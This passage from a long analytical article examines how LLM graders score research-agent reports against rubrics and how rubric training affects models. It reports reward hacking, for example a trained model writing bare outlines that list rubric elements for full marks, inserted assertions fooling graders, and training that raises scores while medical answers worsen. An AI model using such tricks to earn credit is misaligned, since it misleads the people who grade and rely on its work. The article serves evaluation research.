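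A variant of the experiment produced something closer to the hollow risk section. This time the larger model had instructions to write complete answers, with no mention of maximising a score. The model that imitated it later began to write outlines instead of answers, naming every element in the rubric without analysing any of them. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote lines such as "Discuss the performance implications of defragmentation on SSDs" and got 30 points out of 30. By step 896, 42.6 per cent of its responses had at least five bullet points that began with such instructions. Some of those could be legitimate advice on how to do something, but stricter grading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

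### What an exact quotation can prove

Wang and colleagues used two stricter grading procedures. In the one that lowered the baseline model's score to 0.404, the grader could not credit claims of compliance and had to quote supporting text for every content criterion it passed. A further check then removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer. These instructions alone lowered the score to 0.422, and the check removed only another 0.018. Because the two instructions were introduced together, the experiment can't show which had more effect.

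The other procedure asks GPT-4o-mini for two verdicts on each criterion: whether an ordinary grader would pass the answer, and whether the answer still deserves to pass once shortcuts are ignored. The listed shortcuts include addressing the grader, describing the answer as complete, planning content without supplying it, and repeating the criterion's keywords without the explanation or calculation it requires. When specific lines support a verdict, GPT-4o-mini must cite them by number and quote them exactly, and a script checks that the quoted words appear in those lines. When the support is spread over the whole response, GPT-4o-mini can say so instead of quoting.

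This second procedure allows the two verdicts to differ only if the grader is highly confident that it has found a clear shortcut, so doubtful cases keep their points. It also uses GPT-4o-mini, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as their weak grader. A model that overlooks a missing reason in its first verdict could easily overlook it again in the second.

The script confirms that the quoted words are in the answer, but not that they meet the criterion. For example, if the criterion is "analyses the main risk of the purchase", a grader could pass the hospital's generic passage and quote "The hospital should monitor these risks closely" exactly, with the right line number. The script would accept the quotation because the sentence is in the answer.

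Quotations help most when a grader has credited something the writer never said. If the report never says that the union must agree, the grader has no such sentence to quote. The grader may still quote the line about consulting staff representatives and treat it as equivalent, and checking that the quotation matches the report word for word can't detect that mistake. Quotations can also make a real analysis look weaker than it is. The hospital's break-even calculation runs over several sentences, and a grader that has to choose one or two may pick the least informative.

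*RubricArmor* (2026), a method for generating rubrics, also instructs the grader to use "the actual answer rather than claims of compliance". The grader must not impose quality requirements that the criterion doesn't state. That is fair to the writer, but it means the grader must still give credit for a mention when the criterion only asks whether an element is present.

### Graders on long reports

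The experiments on wrongly given credit and claims of compliance used answers to medical and scientific questions. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 graders on reports from research agents, which averaged 7,100 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words. People had already decided whether each report met its criterion, following guidelines that required them to reject a report if it discussed a related topic but left out a required comparison, number, step or conclusion.

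The best grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of 94.7 per cent, which is the average of its accuracy on met and unmet criteria. The human annotators averaged 94.5 per cent against the final labels. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), which uses financial research reports, graders also agreed with experts slightly more often than experts agreed with one another. These results are the strongest evidence that leniency is a problem of weak graders and may fade as models improve.

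Even a grader with a small error rate wrongly passes a noticeable number of criteria, because agents' reports fail so many. Of the 1,615 criteria that Peng and colleagues applied to research reports, 984 were unmet. GPT-5.4 graded them with a balanced accuracy of 91.4 per cent. If it was equally accurate on met and unmet criteria, it passed about 85 unmet criteria along with 577 met ones, so roughly one pass in eight was wrong. Its accuracy was 86.4 per cent on criteria about reasoning, compared with 95.1 per cent on those about format.

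These figures may also overstate graders' accuracy, because the researchers removed criteria that combined several independent conditions or called for subjective judgement. Compound criteria were the largest source of wrong credit in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. Even among the criteria the researchers kept, giving credit for partly met criteria was one of the two main kinds of error. One criterion required a table row to give a study's title, the F-test statistic and the study's treatment of industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead.

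The other main error was demanding too much. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a filter for copied code because it didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard. Such errors help explain why telling graders to be strict didn't help much. When Peng and colleagues required explicit and complete satisfaction of each criterion, four of the six graders they tried became 2.5 to 4.0 points less accurate on research reports, and the other two improved by a point or less.

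Asking the same grader several times and taking the majority verdict raised accuracy by about a point at most. Voting can correct an occasional error, but it makes an error the grader usually makes even more likely. If a grader has a 40 per cent chance of judging a criterion correctly, the majority of three attempts is right only 35 per cent of the time. Using different models looks more promising. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1 per cent on average, so one model could often catch another's mistake.

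### Padding and inserted keywords

*RubricAtlas* (2026) tests whether graders give lower scores when an analysis is removed from a long report. The researchers deleted every passage that answered a particular question from 30 agent-written reports. The average score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 under one grader and from 0.57 to 0.19 under another, while scores for unrelated questions barely changed. Neither lengthening the reports by 40 per cent with irrelevant text nor duplicating paragraphs produced a detectable gain, though with so few reports the test could have missed a gain of up to about 3 points.

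So these graders don't simply reward length. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which examines how models judge research reports, attributes only 7.7 per cent of errors to mistaking length, organisation or formatting for depth, and 63.5 per cent to judging reports on features outside the rubric. But the padding test in *RubricAtlas* uses text from an unrelated subject, which is easy to ignore. It doesn't test sentences about the required elements, which an agent trying to please a grader would add.

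Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, inserted relevant phrases into short advertisements for cryptoassets. Graders had to decide whether each advertisement complied with one of two British financial rules. They were easier to fool on the rule that requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. When Sarkar added short assertions such as "Client can absorb a total loss" to advertisements that broke this rule, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B fell to 0.27, from 0.74 on ordinary advertisements. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same model as their strong grader.

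The fall in accuracy overstates the effect of the phrases, because only about half of the ordinary advertisements broke the rule. The other published scores imply that the grader was already passing about half of those offending advertisements before the alterations, so the share it caught fell from roughly a half to a quarter, not from three-quarters. Under the other rule, which requires promotions to be fair, clear and not misleading, accuracy fell only from 0.96 to 0.92. Sarkar suggests that a bare assertion can look like evidence of a customer's circumstances but not of overall fairness. Only 28 advertisements were altered across the two rules, so the exact figures are uncertain.

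The hospital's report could contain the same kind of assertion, such as "The hospital has assessed the effect of unrecorded swaps and found it manageable." A grader that accepts this sentence as evidence that somebody has dealt with the risk would pass it, although the report contains no such assessment.

### Does a better criterion make the grader matter less?

Some researchers think graders get too much of the blame. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had three Claude models grade security reports on fictional computer systems, some correct and others with a planted flaw, such as a missed or invented finding. Without a list of checks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that had missed a finding, and the other two models passed at least three-quarters of them. With six specific handwritten checks, Sonnet caught every flaw and still passed about 96 per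 cent of the correct reports. Switching to either of the other models changed the pass rate for correct reports by only a few points.

This is good evidence that specific criteria can make a grader strict. However, the planted flaws were missed findings, invented findings, findings about the wrong resource and exaggerated consequences. None was a finding that the report named correctly but failed to analyse. The reports also didn't come from a model that had learned to exploit these graders, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues found the highest rates of wrong credit after long training against a weak grader.

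Lin (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, using answers to Taiwanese national examinations. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences between the grading models for 0.2 per cent. Expensive graders gave almost the same marks as cheap ones. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well raised scores by 7.4 per cent of full marks and lowered a measure of agreement between graders from 0.888 to 0.628. Without it, graders could still tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question, where they could work out the solution themselves.

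Agreement between graders doesn't show that the credit is deserved, because they may all be lenient in the same way. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026), four models graded the work logs of agents analysing biological data. The graders' scores had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another but only 0.24 with whether the agent reached the right conclusion. The second figure is low partly because only 47 of the 792 attempts succeeded, and partly because the rubric gave credit for progress along the way. Successful attempts averaged 72 per cent, but unsuccessful ones still averaged 46 per cent.

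The hospital's question has no official answer, so its grader is closer to the one in Lin's experiment that had no answer key. A rubric writer can supply part of a key by calculating the break-even point beforehand and putting it, about 890 swaps, in the criterion. The grader then only has to check whether the report reaches that figure from the hospital's own records. If the criterion says only "discusses the financial risk adequately", a lenient grader may give credit for a single sentence about the risk.

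## What happens when a model is trained on the checklist or shown it?

A strict grader with a precise criterion can tell a report that works out the break-even point from one that only mentions swaps. But the rubric also affects what a model writes when a developer trains the model on it or a client shows it to the model. In two studies that trained small models on medical rubrics, scores went up while the answers got worse by other measures.

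### Two medical training studies

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions. The reversal mentioned earlier came from their run with the strong training grader. On 500 test questions, three stronger models mostly preferred the trained model when they had the rubric (85.8 per cent) and the untrained model when they didn't (78.4 per cent). Because the training grader was strong, undeserved credit explains less of this result than it would if the grader had been weak.

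The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7. The last column shows the change when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions.

| Average rating | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
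| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The judges' instructions were to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer with none, which may have made the overall decline look larger. A reader who wanted thoroughness might have rated the longer answers higher. The researchers attribute the smaller effects on HealthBench to its more balanced rubrics. But neither the training nor these ratings used those rubrics, so differences between the questions seem a likelier reason.

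Training helped most with the criteria that are easiest to meet by naming something. By weight, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share for criteria on correctness and avoiding faults fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Among the presence criteria, safety disclaimers gained 35 points, topic mentions 23, lists 18 and specific statements 13. Criteria on style gained only 6 points, but the untrained model already met more than half of those. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, though not a higher proportion of them. The trained model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

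*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal, measured with two sets of criteria instead of overall impressions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics three times, with different random seeds, and tested it on HealthBench. Its coverage score on each question's own criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a second set, which physicians had agreed on, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The second set has only about two criteria per question, and they test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the particular person, for example by stating clearly that someone needs emergency care. Neither set was in the training data, but the question-specific criteria resemble the training rubrics. The same grader applied both sets, so the gap comes from what the criteria measure.

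One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters, well over a thousand words, and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion requires that a referral to emergency care not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking that care, so the trained model could lose credit even if its answer included the referral.

The researchers repeated the 300-step training and tested the model every 50 steps. By the first test, its score on the physicians' criteria had dropped from 55.8 to 35.9. The score of a model twice the size fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Both models are far smaller than those behind commercial research agents, so these figures may not apply to such agents. The test also ended after one answer, whereas a doctor would probably begin by asking how old the baby was.

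No physician graded the answers in either study. On a separate set of answers that physicians had labelled, the main grader in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scored 0.62 for agreement with the physicians, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. The gap was wider on criteria about complex responses, where the grader scored 0.45 and the average physician 0.57.

### Unstated faults or added points

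The two groups of researchers explain the reversal differently. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to the shortage of criteria that penalize faults, though they describe their evidence as correlational. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to additive scoring.

The paper that gives the second explanation first tests several others by changing one thing at a time. The penalty for drifting, in the last two rows, discourages the model from moving away from the word choices of its untrained version.

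| Training on medical rubrics | Physicians' criteria | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Standard | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Reweighted criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Light penalty for drifting | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Heavy penalty for drifting | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Halving the length limit made the answers 42 per cent shorter but barely improved them. They were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this test alone can't rule out that length starts to do harm well before 6,800 characters. A model trained on the same criteria with a different scoring rule provides better evidence against length as the cause. Its answers averaged 10,700 characters and still scored 36.7 on the physicians' criteria, nearly 10 points more than the shorter answers did.

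The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to duplicates and formatting, and penalised needless tests, but this didn't help. However, critical criteria made up only 13.5 per cent of the list. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, tripling would have raised the critical ones to just under 40 per cent of the positive weight, leaving plenty of easy points to collect. The result rules out moderate reweighting as a solution, but not every possible set of weights. *Rubric Dropout* also trained models on medical rubrics, and tested giving more weight to the criteria on which a model's own answers differed most. This did slightly worse than no reweighting (27.0 against 28.2 on difficult HealthBench questions).

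A light penalty on drift eliminated most of the gain in coverage without protecting the answers. The researchers say the heavy penalty worked only because it stopped the model from learning. That slightly overstates the problem, since the model still kept about a third of the coverage gain and avoided more than four-fifths of the loss. But no penalty they tried preserved the full gain while preventing the harm.

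Two other models also found that the trained answers met fewer of the physicians' criteria, so the fall is not specific to the main evaluator. One model's score for the answers fell from 33.7 to 14.4, and the score from the other, which belongs to the same family as the training grader, fell from 78.0 to 69.8. These checks changed only the grader of the finished answers. Every rubric-trained model had learned from the same training grader, whose mistakes could have contributed to the loss. In 27.5 per cent of cases before training and about 45 per cent afterwards, a model from that grader's family passed physicians' criteria that the main evaluator failed.

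Other work suggests that the training grader matters. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced their weak training grader with the strong one, overall quality on medical questions fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26, as judged by GPT-5.4. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments that produced reward hacking by adding known biases to the rewards.

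**Supervised training.** The researchers also trained the model to imitate about 26,000 finished answers released with the rubric collection, each chosen from six candidates because it had the highest rubric score. This raised the model's score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 66.3, and it also covered more of the question-specific criteria. So neither the collection nor moderate selection by rubric score inevitably leads to bad habits. Picking the best of six selects for rubric score far less strongly than hundreds of training steps spent searching for whatever scores highest.

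The most useful evidence on the dispute comes from two further changes, which the researchers made separately and together. In the first, the criteria stay the same, but the grader reads the whole checklist and gives a single score from 1 to 10. In the second, scoring stays additive, but the researchers add a criterion that the answer should respond to what the user asked, stay within scope and suit the person asking. The table shows the resulting scores on the physicians' criteria.

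| | Criteria scored separately and added | One score for the whole checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Original checklist | 26.0 | 36.7 |
| With the extra criterion | 34.2 | 44.1 |

Of the 28.1 points lost in training, replacing additive scoring with a single score recovered 10.7 on its own, and adding the extra criterion recovered 8.2 on its own. Together they recovered 18.1, close to the sum of the two. Additive scoring and the rubric's omissions therefore look like separate causes whose effects add up, since if either were the only problem, fixing the other should have done little. About 10 points are left for something else, perhaps the training grader.

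The extra criterion probably makes the case for unstated faults look stronger than it is. It nearly duplicates the physicians' criteria, as the researchers acknowledge, and it carried between one-fifth and one-half the weight of the entire original checklist. The evidence for additive scoring as a cause is also weaker outside medicine. In science, using a single score instead recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost on a general test of appropriateness.

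### Where rubric training helped

That general test has four criteria: the answer addresses the main request first, fits the user's circumstances, includes only useful material without repetition, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The researchers applied it in four domains. They also asked two judge models to compare answers from the trained and untrained models without a rubric. The last two columns show how often each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and verdicts that changed when the order of the answers was reversed.

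| Domain | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred untrained | GPT-5.6-luna preferred untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Writing is a clear exception, and the researchers don't give a definite reason. Additive scoring was used there too, so it can't be harmful everywhere.

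In science, the judges disagreed almost completely about the same answers. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro specifically about repetition and unhelpful material, it passed at most 1 per cent of the trained answers it preferred, compared with 35 to 42 per cent of the untrained ones. In an overall comparison, it apparently gave the extra completeness more weight than the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. Clients could disagree about a long report in the same way, so whether such training makes answers worse depends partly on how much the reader values coverage.

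ResearchQA is a set of scholarly questions drawn from survey articles, and breadth is a large part of what the person asking wants. Rubric training raised the 4B model's coverage from 51.8 to 62.9. A version trained to satisfy groups of criteria together scored slightly lower, at 61.1, because it sometimes left out niche methods that the standard version listed. Answering these questions is closer to writing a research report than answering a parent's question about a fever is, so this result counts in favour of rubric training.

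But the gain may depend on when training stops. *Rubric Dropout* trained the larger Qwen3-8B on science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, and had a stronger model score its ResearchQA answers every 20 steps. The score peaked at 67.5 near step 200 and had fallen to about 46 by step 600. By then the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, much like a report that has a section for every required element but no substance in any of them.

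*Rubric Dropout* also breaks down its results by the kind of content required. At step 600, the model trained on the full rubric met 41.9 per cent of the criteria requiring comparisons and 52.4 per cent of those on limitations. A model trained with a random half of each rubric left out at every step met 55.9 and 64.8 per cent. The gap was much smaller for criteria requiring examples, at 59.5 against 63.4 per cent. Training on the full rubric thus seems to have harmed analytical content more than examples, although the comparison rests on a single run of each method. Every answer the full-rubric model gave late in training also reached the length limit, so some may have been cut off before they discussed limitations.

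### Showing the writer the list

Changing the instructions can raise a rubric score much faster than training does. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the untrained model the full list of criteria and told it to follow them closely without mentioning them. A criterion counted as met only if all three of the strongest graders agreed. The model's score rose from 0.25 to 0.75 out of 1 on medical questions and from 0.30 to 0.65 on science questions. Training against the weak grader, with the list hidden from the model, never raised these scores above 0.38 in medicine or 0.36 in science.

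The model had the skill to write an answer that met most of the criteria, but it may not have had the knowledge, because the list supplies much of it. For example, a criterion that the answer must state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass gives the model the sentence it needs. The researchers ran this test to check another measurement, and they didn't ask judges without the rubric whether these answers were any better. The scores show how much a visible list can raise coverage, but not how it affects quality.

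*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring quality because it used one rubric to guide the writer and another to grade the result. GPT-5.6-Terra, a far more capable model than those in the training studies, answered 105 HealthBench questions. It then edited each answer as little as possible to meet every criterion of a machine-generated rubric. A separate grader checked the edited answers against rubrics written by experts.

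When the model edited answers to meet rubrics generated by Claude Opus 5, the answers gained 11 per cent of the expert criteria they had previously failed. With rubrics from two other models, the gain was not clearly different from zero. When the model edited an answer to meet just one criterion the answer had failed, 82 to 87 per cent of the edits changed nothing on the experts' list. When the model instead edited answers to fail the generated rubric, they lost 55 to 70 per cent of the expert criteria they had passed.

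The problem may not be specific to the generated rubrics, because editing answers to pass the experts' rubric didn't reliably raise scores on the generated ones either. Two sensible rubrics for the same question seem to agree much more on what makes an answer bad than on what it still lacks. If so, a writer who works through one visible rubric will mostly raise the answer's score on that rubric. The instruction to change as little as possible also encourages short insertions, and a writer free to rethink the whole answer might do better.

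Dietz, Li and colleagues compared hidden and visible lists in *Insider Knowledge* (2026), using reports with citations. They took 19 report requests from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems. For each request, human assessors had read the source documents and written 10 to 20 question-and-answer pairs, called *nuggets*, that a good report should cover. The researchers' report-writing system, Crucible, normally writes its own questions from the documents it finds, picks out sentences that answer them and assembles those sentences into a report. For the experiment, they gave it the assessors' nuggets instead.

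When Crucible had access to the list of nuggets, the share covered in its reports rose by 44 to 59 per cent. When it could also use the grader's own prompts to discard sentences that would fail, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1 on every measure, including the share of nuggets covered and the share of citations that supported their sentences. The same language model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote and graded the reports, which made the grader's verdicts easier to predict. In a later TREC evaluation, which the researchers entered without access to the list, improving Crucible's own questions raised its share of nuggets only from 0.27 to 0.33.

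Dietz and colleagues don't regard the near-perfect scores as a real achievement. For one request, about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, they compared an ordinary report with one written using both the list and the grader's prompts. They couldn't agree on which had more relevant facts. Some liked the ordinary report's wide range of figures on court cases and settlements, while one trusted the other report's citations more. A single pair of reports, read by the people who built the system, is thin evidence. Even so, a near-perfect score should have come with a more obvious improvement. Nuggets also only test whether information is present, so the experiment doesn't show whether a visible list leads to more or less analysis.

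They recommend testing systems on platforms that keep the lists and grading prompts hidden. This works only if the writer can't guess what is on the list. Without seeing the assessors' questions, Crucible generated one of them, about how much a court had ordered Roundup's maker to pay a particular plaintiff. The hospital's four headings would be far easier to guess, since almost any agent would cover risks, limitations, alternatives and stakeholders. The hospital would gain more by giving the agent the headings and withholding the break-even figure of about 890 swaps, which the agent could reach only by doing the analysis.

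## How often do reports from research agents cover elements without analysing them?

No benchmark counts how often an agent mentions an element without analysing it, but several score coverage and analysis separately, and one sorts the faults in reports by type. The results below come from agents' reports or AI-written literature reviews, not from short answers.

### Coverage and reasoning in late 2026

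*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 40 research tasks in Chinese and English. A language model scored coverage by rating from 1 to 5 how well each report met each requirement of its task, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The model scored reasoning and synthesis (how well a report combines its findings into an answer) by comparing reports in pairs, so those scores estimate how well a report does relative to other reports on the same task.

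| Agent | Coverage | Reasoning | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 93.6 | 82.6 | 78.8 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research (GPT-6) | 93.1 | 74.8 | 73.7 |
| Kimi Researcher (K3) | 90.9 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| Claude Research (Opus 5) | 86.7 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
| MiniMax Agent (M3) | 84.4 | 47.3 | 46.2 |
| DuMate Deep Research | 82.9 | 35.1 | 37.9 |
| Gemini Deep Research (3.7 Flash) | 81.3 | 35.5 | 27.7 |
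| GPT Researcher (GPT-5.5) | 78.9 | 36.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen Deep Research (3.8 Max) | 70.2 | 16.1 | 14.2 |

The table can't show that most agents cover nearly everything but reason badly, although it looks that way. The reasoning and synthesis columns each average 50, but they would do so even if all nine agents reasoned very well, because the scores come from comparisons in which one report can gain only if another loses.

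Agents with similar coverage can still produce very different reports. Gemini Deep Research covered slightly more of what its tasks required than GPT Researcher did, but scored 19 points lower on synthesis. Across all nine agents, though, those with higher coverage also tended to score higher on reasoning. Ranking the agents by either gives almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93), with only DuMate and GPT Researcher changing places. So the agents that cover more don't seem to do it at the expense of analysis. However, the same model judged coverage and reasoning, and a report that seemed good overall could have scored higher on both. Several of the researchers work for Meituan, which developed LongCat-DeepResearch, the agent that came first in all three columns.

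Meituan's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* shows an even wider gap on an in-house benchmark, where Gemini's agent scored 71.7 for content and 18.6 for analysis. But the analysis scores of the four agents tested also average exactly 50, so they are probably relative too.

*RubricAtlas* comes closer to distinguishing reports that address an element from those that only mention it. Its criteria come from 3,079 Chinese financial reports by professional analysts. One question is what advantage an oil and gas producer has over its rivals and whether that advantage can last. An agent gets part of the credit for naming a strength and backing it with figures, part for comparing the firm with named competitors, and part for explaining what could sustain or erode the advantage. A report that only lists production, reserves and costs would leave most of the question unanswered.

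Ten agents, each built on a different language model, wrote reports on the same 98 tasks. On the questions that most professional reports address, the main grader gave them between 59 and 67 out of 100. On less common questions, which the researchers had screened for analytical depth, they scored between 42 and 54. Every agent scored 13 to 20 points lower on the less common questions. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, dropped from 67.1 to 54.2.

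Human analysts skip the deeper questions too. A typical common question appears in 68 per cent of the professional reports, and a typical deeper one in 28 per cent. This gap is partly due to the researchers using frequency to define the two groups. The analysts' figures also measure whether a report addresses a question at all, while the agents' scores measure how much of the required content it contains. Still, the agents' lower scores on deeper questions are not evidence that agents analyse less deeply than professionals.

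Results on two other benchmarks seem to conflict on whether analysis is the weak point. The LongCat report gives scores on both for four agents. The first three rows come from Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, and the last two from DeepResearch Bench II.

| | Gemini (3.7 Flash) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Claude (Opus 5) | LongCat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit requirements | 76.4 | 83.6 | 79.6 | 87.0 |
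| Unstated requirements | 60.3 | 70.4 | 70.6 | 79.5 |
| Synthesis | 60.4 | 69.1 | 70.3 | 78.9 |
| Facts found | 41.8 | 42.0 | 44.4 | 46.4 |
| Analysis | 51.3 | 52.3 | 51.2 | 60.7 |

On the first benchmark, the agents scored 8 to 16 points lower on synthesis than on the task's explicit requirements. On the second, the share of analysis criteria they met was 7 to 14 points higher than the share of factual criteria.

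The difference probably comes from what the factual criteria require. DeepResearch Bench II takes its criteria from an expert's article that the agents aren't given, and many of these criteria require one particular fact or number, which a sound report could easily leave out. An analysis criterion requires a particular inference, which an agent might reach from other facts. A report might also pass by stating the inference without supporting it, so the higher score doesn't prove that the reasoning was good.

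Both results are compatible with a simpler pattern, in which agents do best on what the client has told them to include. An agent asked to discuss risks will write a section on risks, but nobody has told it that the hospital's biggest risk is unrecorded shift swaps.

### How much of the shortfall is partial treatment?

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues scored three agents twice, once giving half credit for partly met criteria and once giving none. Each partly met criterion adds half its weight to the gap between the two scores, so doubling the gap gives the share of the rubric's weight that an agent only partly met. For Gemini's agent, that share was 2 × (0.677 − 0.615) = 0.124, or 12.4 per cent.

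| Agent | Score with half credit | Score without | Weight partly met | Weight not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.677 | 0.615 | 12.4% | 26.1% |
| OpenAI | 0.664 | 0.597 | 13.4% | 26.9% |
| Perplexity | 0.566 | 0.487 | 15.8% | 35.5% |

The last two columns are approximate because some criteria have negative weights. A report that partly commits a fault receives half the penalty under the first method and none under the second, which narrows the gap between the two methods. The true share of partly met criteria is therefore at least the figure in the table, and the true share of unmet criteria is at most the figure shown.

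By this estimate, about a third of the weight that the agents failed to earn in full was on criteria they partly met. The other two-thirds was on criteria they didn't meet at all.

The middle verdict only roughly indicates how often reports mention an element without analysing it. A report that leaves out one of several facts can also receive that verdict, and some mere mentions pass in full or fail outright. Graders also agreed with people much less often when they could choose the middle verdict, which makes the 12 to 16 per cent figure less reliable.

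The high share of failures from unstated requirements and synthesis depends partly on how many criteria of each kind the rubrics contain, and unstated requirements are one of the two largest categories. The newer scores by category are rates, so they avoid this problem, and they show the same weakness in a milder form. Synthesis failures seem to matter more, because they were mainly on criteria that the rubric writers considered mandatory, while most of the unstated requirements that agents missed were optional.

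The best score on this benchmark has since risen from 67.7 to 79.8 out of 100, according to LongCat's developer. Gemini's agent, however, scored 64.9 in the newer test, slightly below its 2025 score.

### Shallow, narrow and invented

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, a study by the OPPO AI Agent Team, can also be used to estimate how common thin treatment is. It covers about 1,000 reports, again written by agents from 2025. Five language models proposed types of failure, and human experts helped to refine them into a list of 14.

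Two of the types describe shallow coverage fairly directly. "Lack of analytical depth" made up 11.1 per cent of all failures, and "redundant content piling", which the researchers describe as wordy text with little insight, made up 2.5 per cent, for a total of 13.6 per cent. Adding "deficient analytical rigor" (4.3 per cent) raises the total to 17.9 per cent, although some of those cases are probably errors of method. Invented support (19.0 per cent) and gathering too little information (16.3 per cent) were each more common than any of these three types.

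These figures are shares of failures, and a single report can contain several failures or none, so they don't mean that one report in six was shallow.

"Limited analytical scope" accounted for 0.9 per cent of the failures. Taken at face value, agents were about 12 times as likely to analyse something too thinly as to look at too few things. That ratio is probably too high, because a missing topic could also count as misunderstanding the request or departing from the required content, which together made up another 21.3 per cent.

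The researchers also gave each of the 100 tasks a checklist of three to five items. They scored each report's depth by comparing it with a reference report, and a score of 50 meant the two were equally good. Tongyi-DeepResearch had the second-highest pass rate on the checklists (67.5 per cent) but the lowest depth score (24.6). Gemini's agent passed slightly fewer items (63.0 per cent) but scored 49.9 for depth.

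Across all 13 entries, the rank correlation between checklist pass rate and depth is 0.24, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few systems. A client could have learned almost nothing about the depth of an agent's reports from its pass rate. Gemini's agent wrote the reference reports, which may have raised the scores of its newer versions, but excluding Gemini would make the correlation even weaker.

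This differs greatly from the 0.93 correlation between coverage and reasoning that Wu and colleagues found among the agents they tested. One possible reason is that their grader used a five-point scale to rate how well a report met each requirement, instead of marking it pass or fail. They also used about 17 coverage criteria per task on average, compared with three to five items here. A short yes-or-no checklist seems a particularly poor guide to how well a report analyses its subject.

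### Better presented than argued

Good presentation can also make a report seem better analysed than it is. *DEER* scored reports from five research agents on 50 expert-level tasks, using a scale from 1 to 10. The rows below run from the highest average score to the lowest.

| | WebThinker | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and style | 7.32 | 7.05 | 7.41 | 7.17 | 7.51 |
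| Ethics | 7.05 | 7.12 | 7.25 | 7.37 | 7.52 |
| Sufficient evidence | 6.38 | 7.90 | 7.61 | 5.66 | 6.89 |
| Reliable claims and citations | 6.09 | 6.44 | 5.90 | 5.96 | 6.97 |
| Structure | 5.87 | 5.12 | 6.53 | 5.89 | 6.49 |
| Analytical soundness | 4.74 | 4.80 | 5.56 | 5.31 | 5.33 |
| Fulfilling the request | 4.38 | 4.22 | 4.66 | 4.51 | 4.79 |

All five agents scored lowest on fulfilling the request and second lowest on analysis. On average, they scored 7.3 for style and 5.1 for analytical soundness. The hospital's generic risk section would fit this pattern because it has a clear heading and correct grammar but doesn't help the director decide.

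Scope had one of the weakest scores within "fulfilling the request". The agents often failed to say what their reports covered, what they left out and which assumptions lay behind those choices. Scope overlaps with limitations, one of the hospital's required elements, which suggests that agents handle limitations poorly even when the rest of the report is fluent.

The two-point gap between style and analysis is harder to interpret. A 7 for style and a 5 for analysis may mean that the analysis was worse, or that the grader scores analysis more strictly. Scores for expert-written reports on the same tasks would help to settle this, but the main results cover only AI systems.

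### AI-written literature reviews

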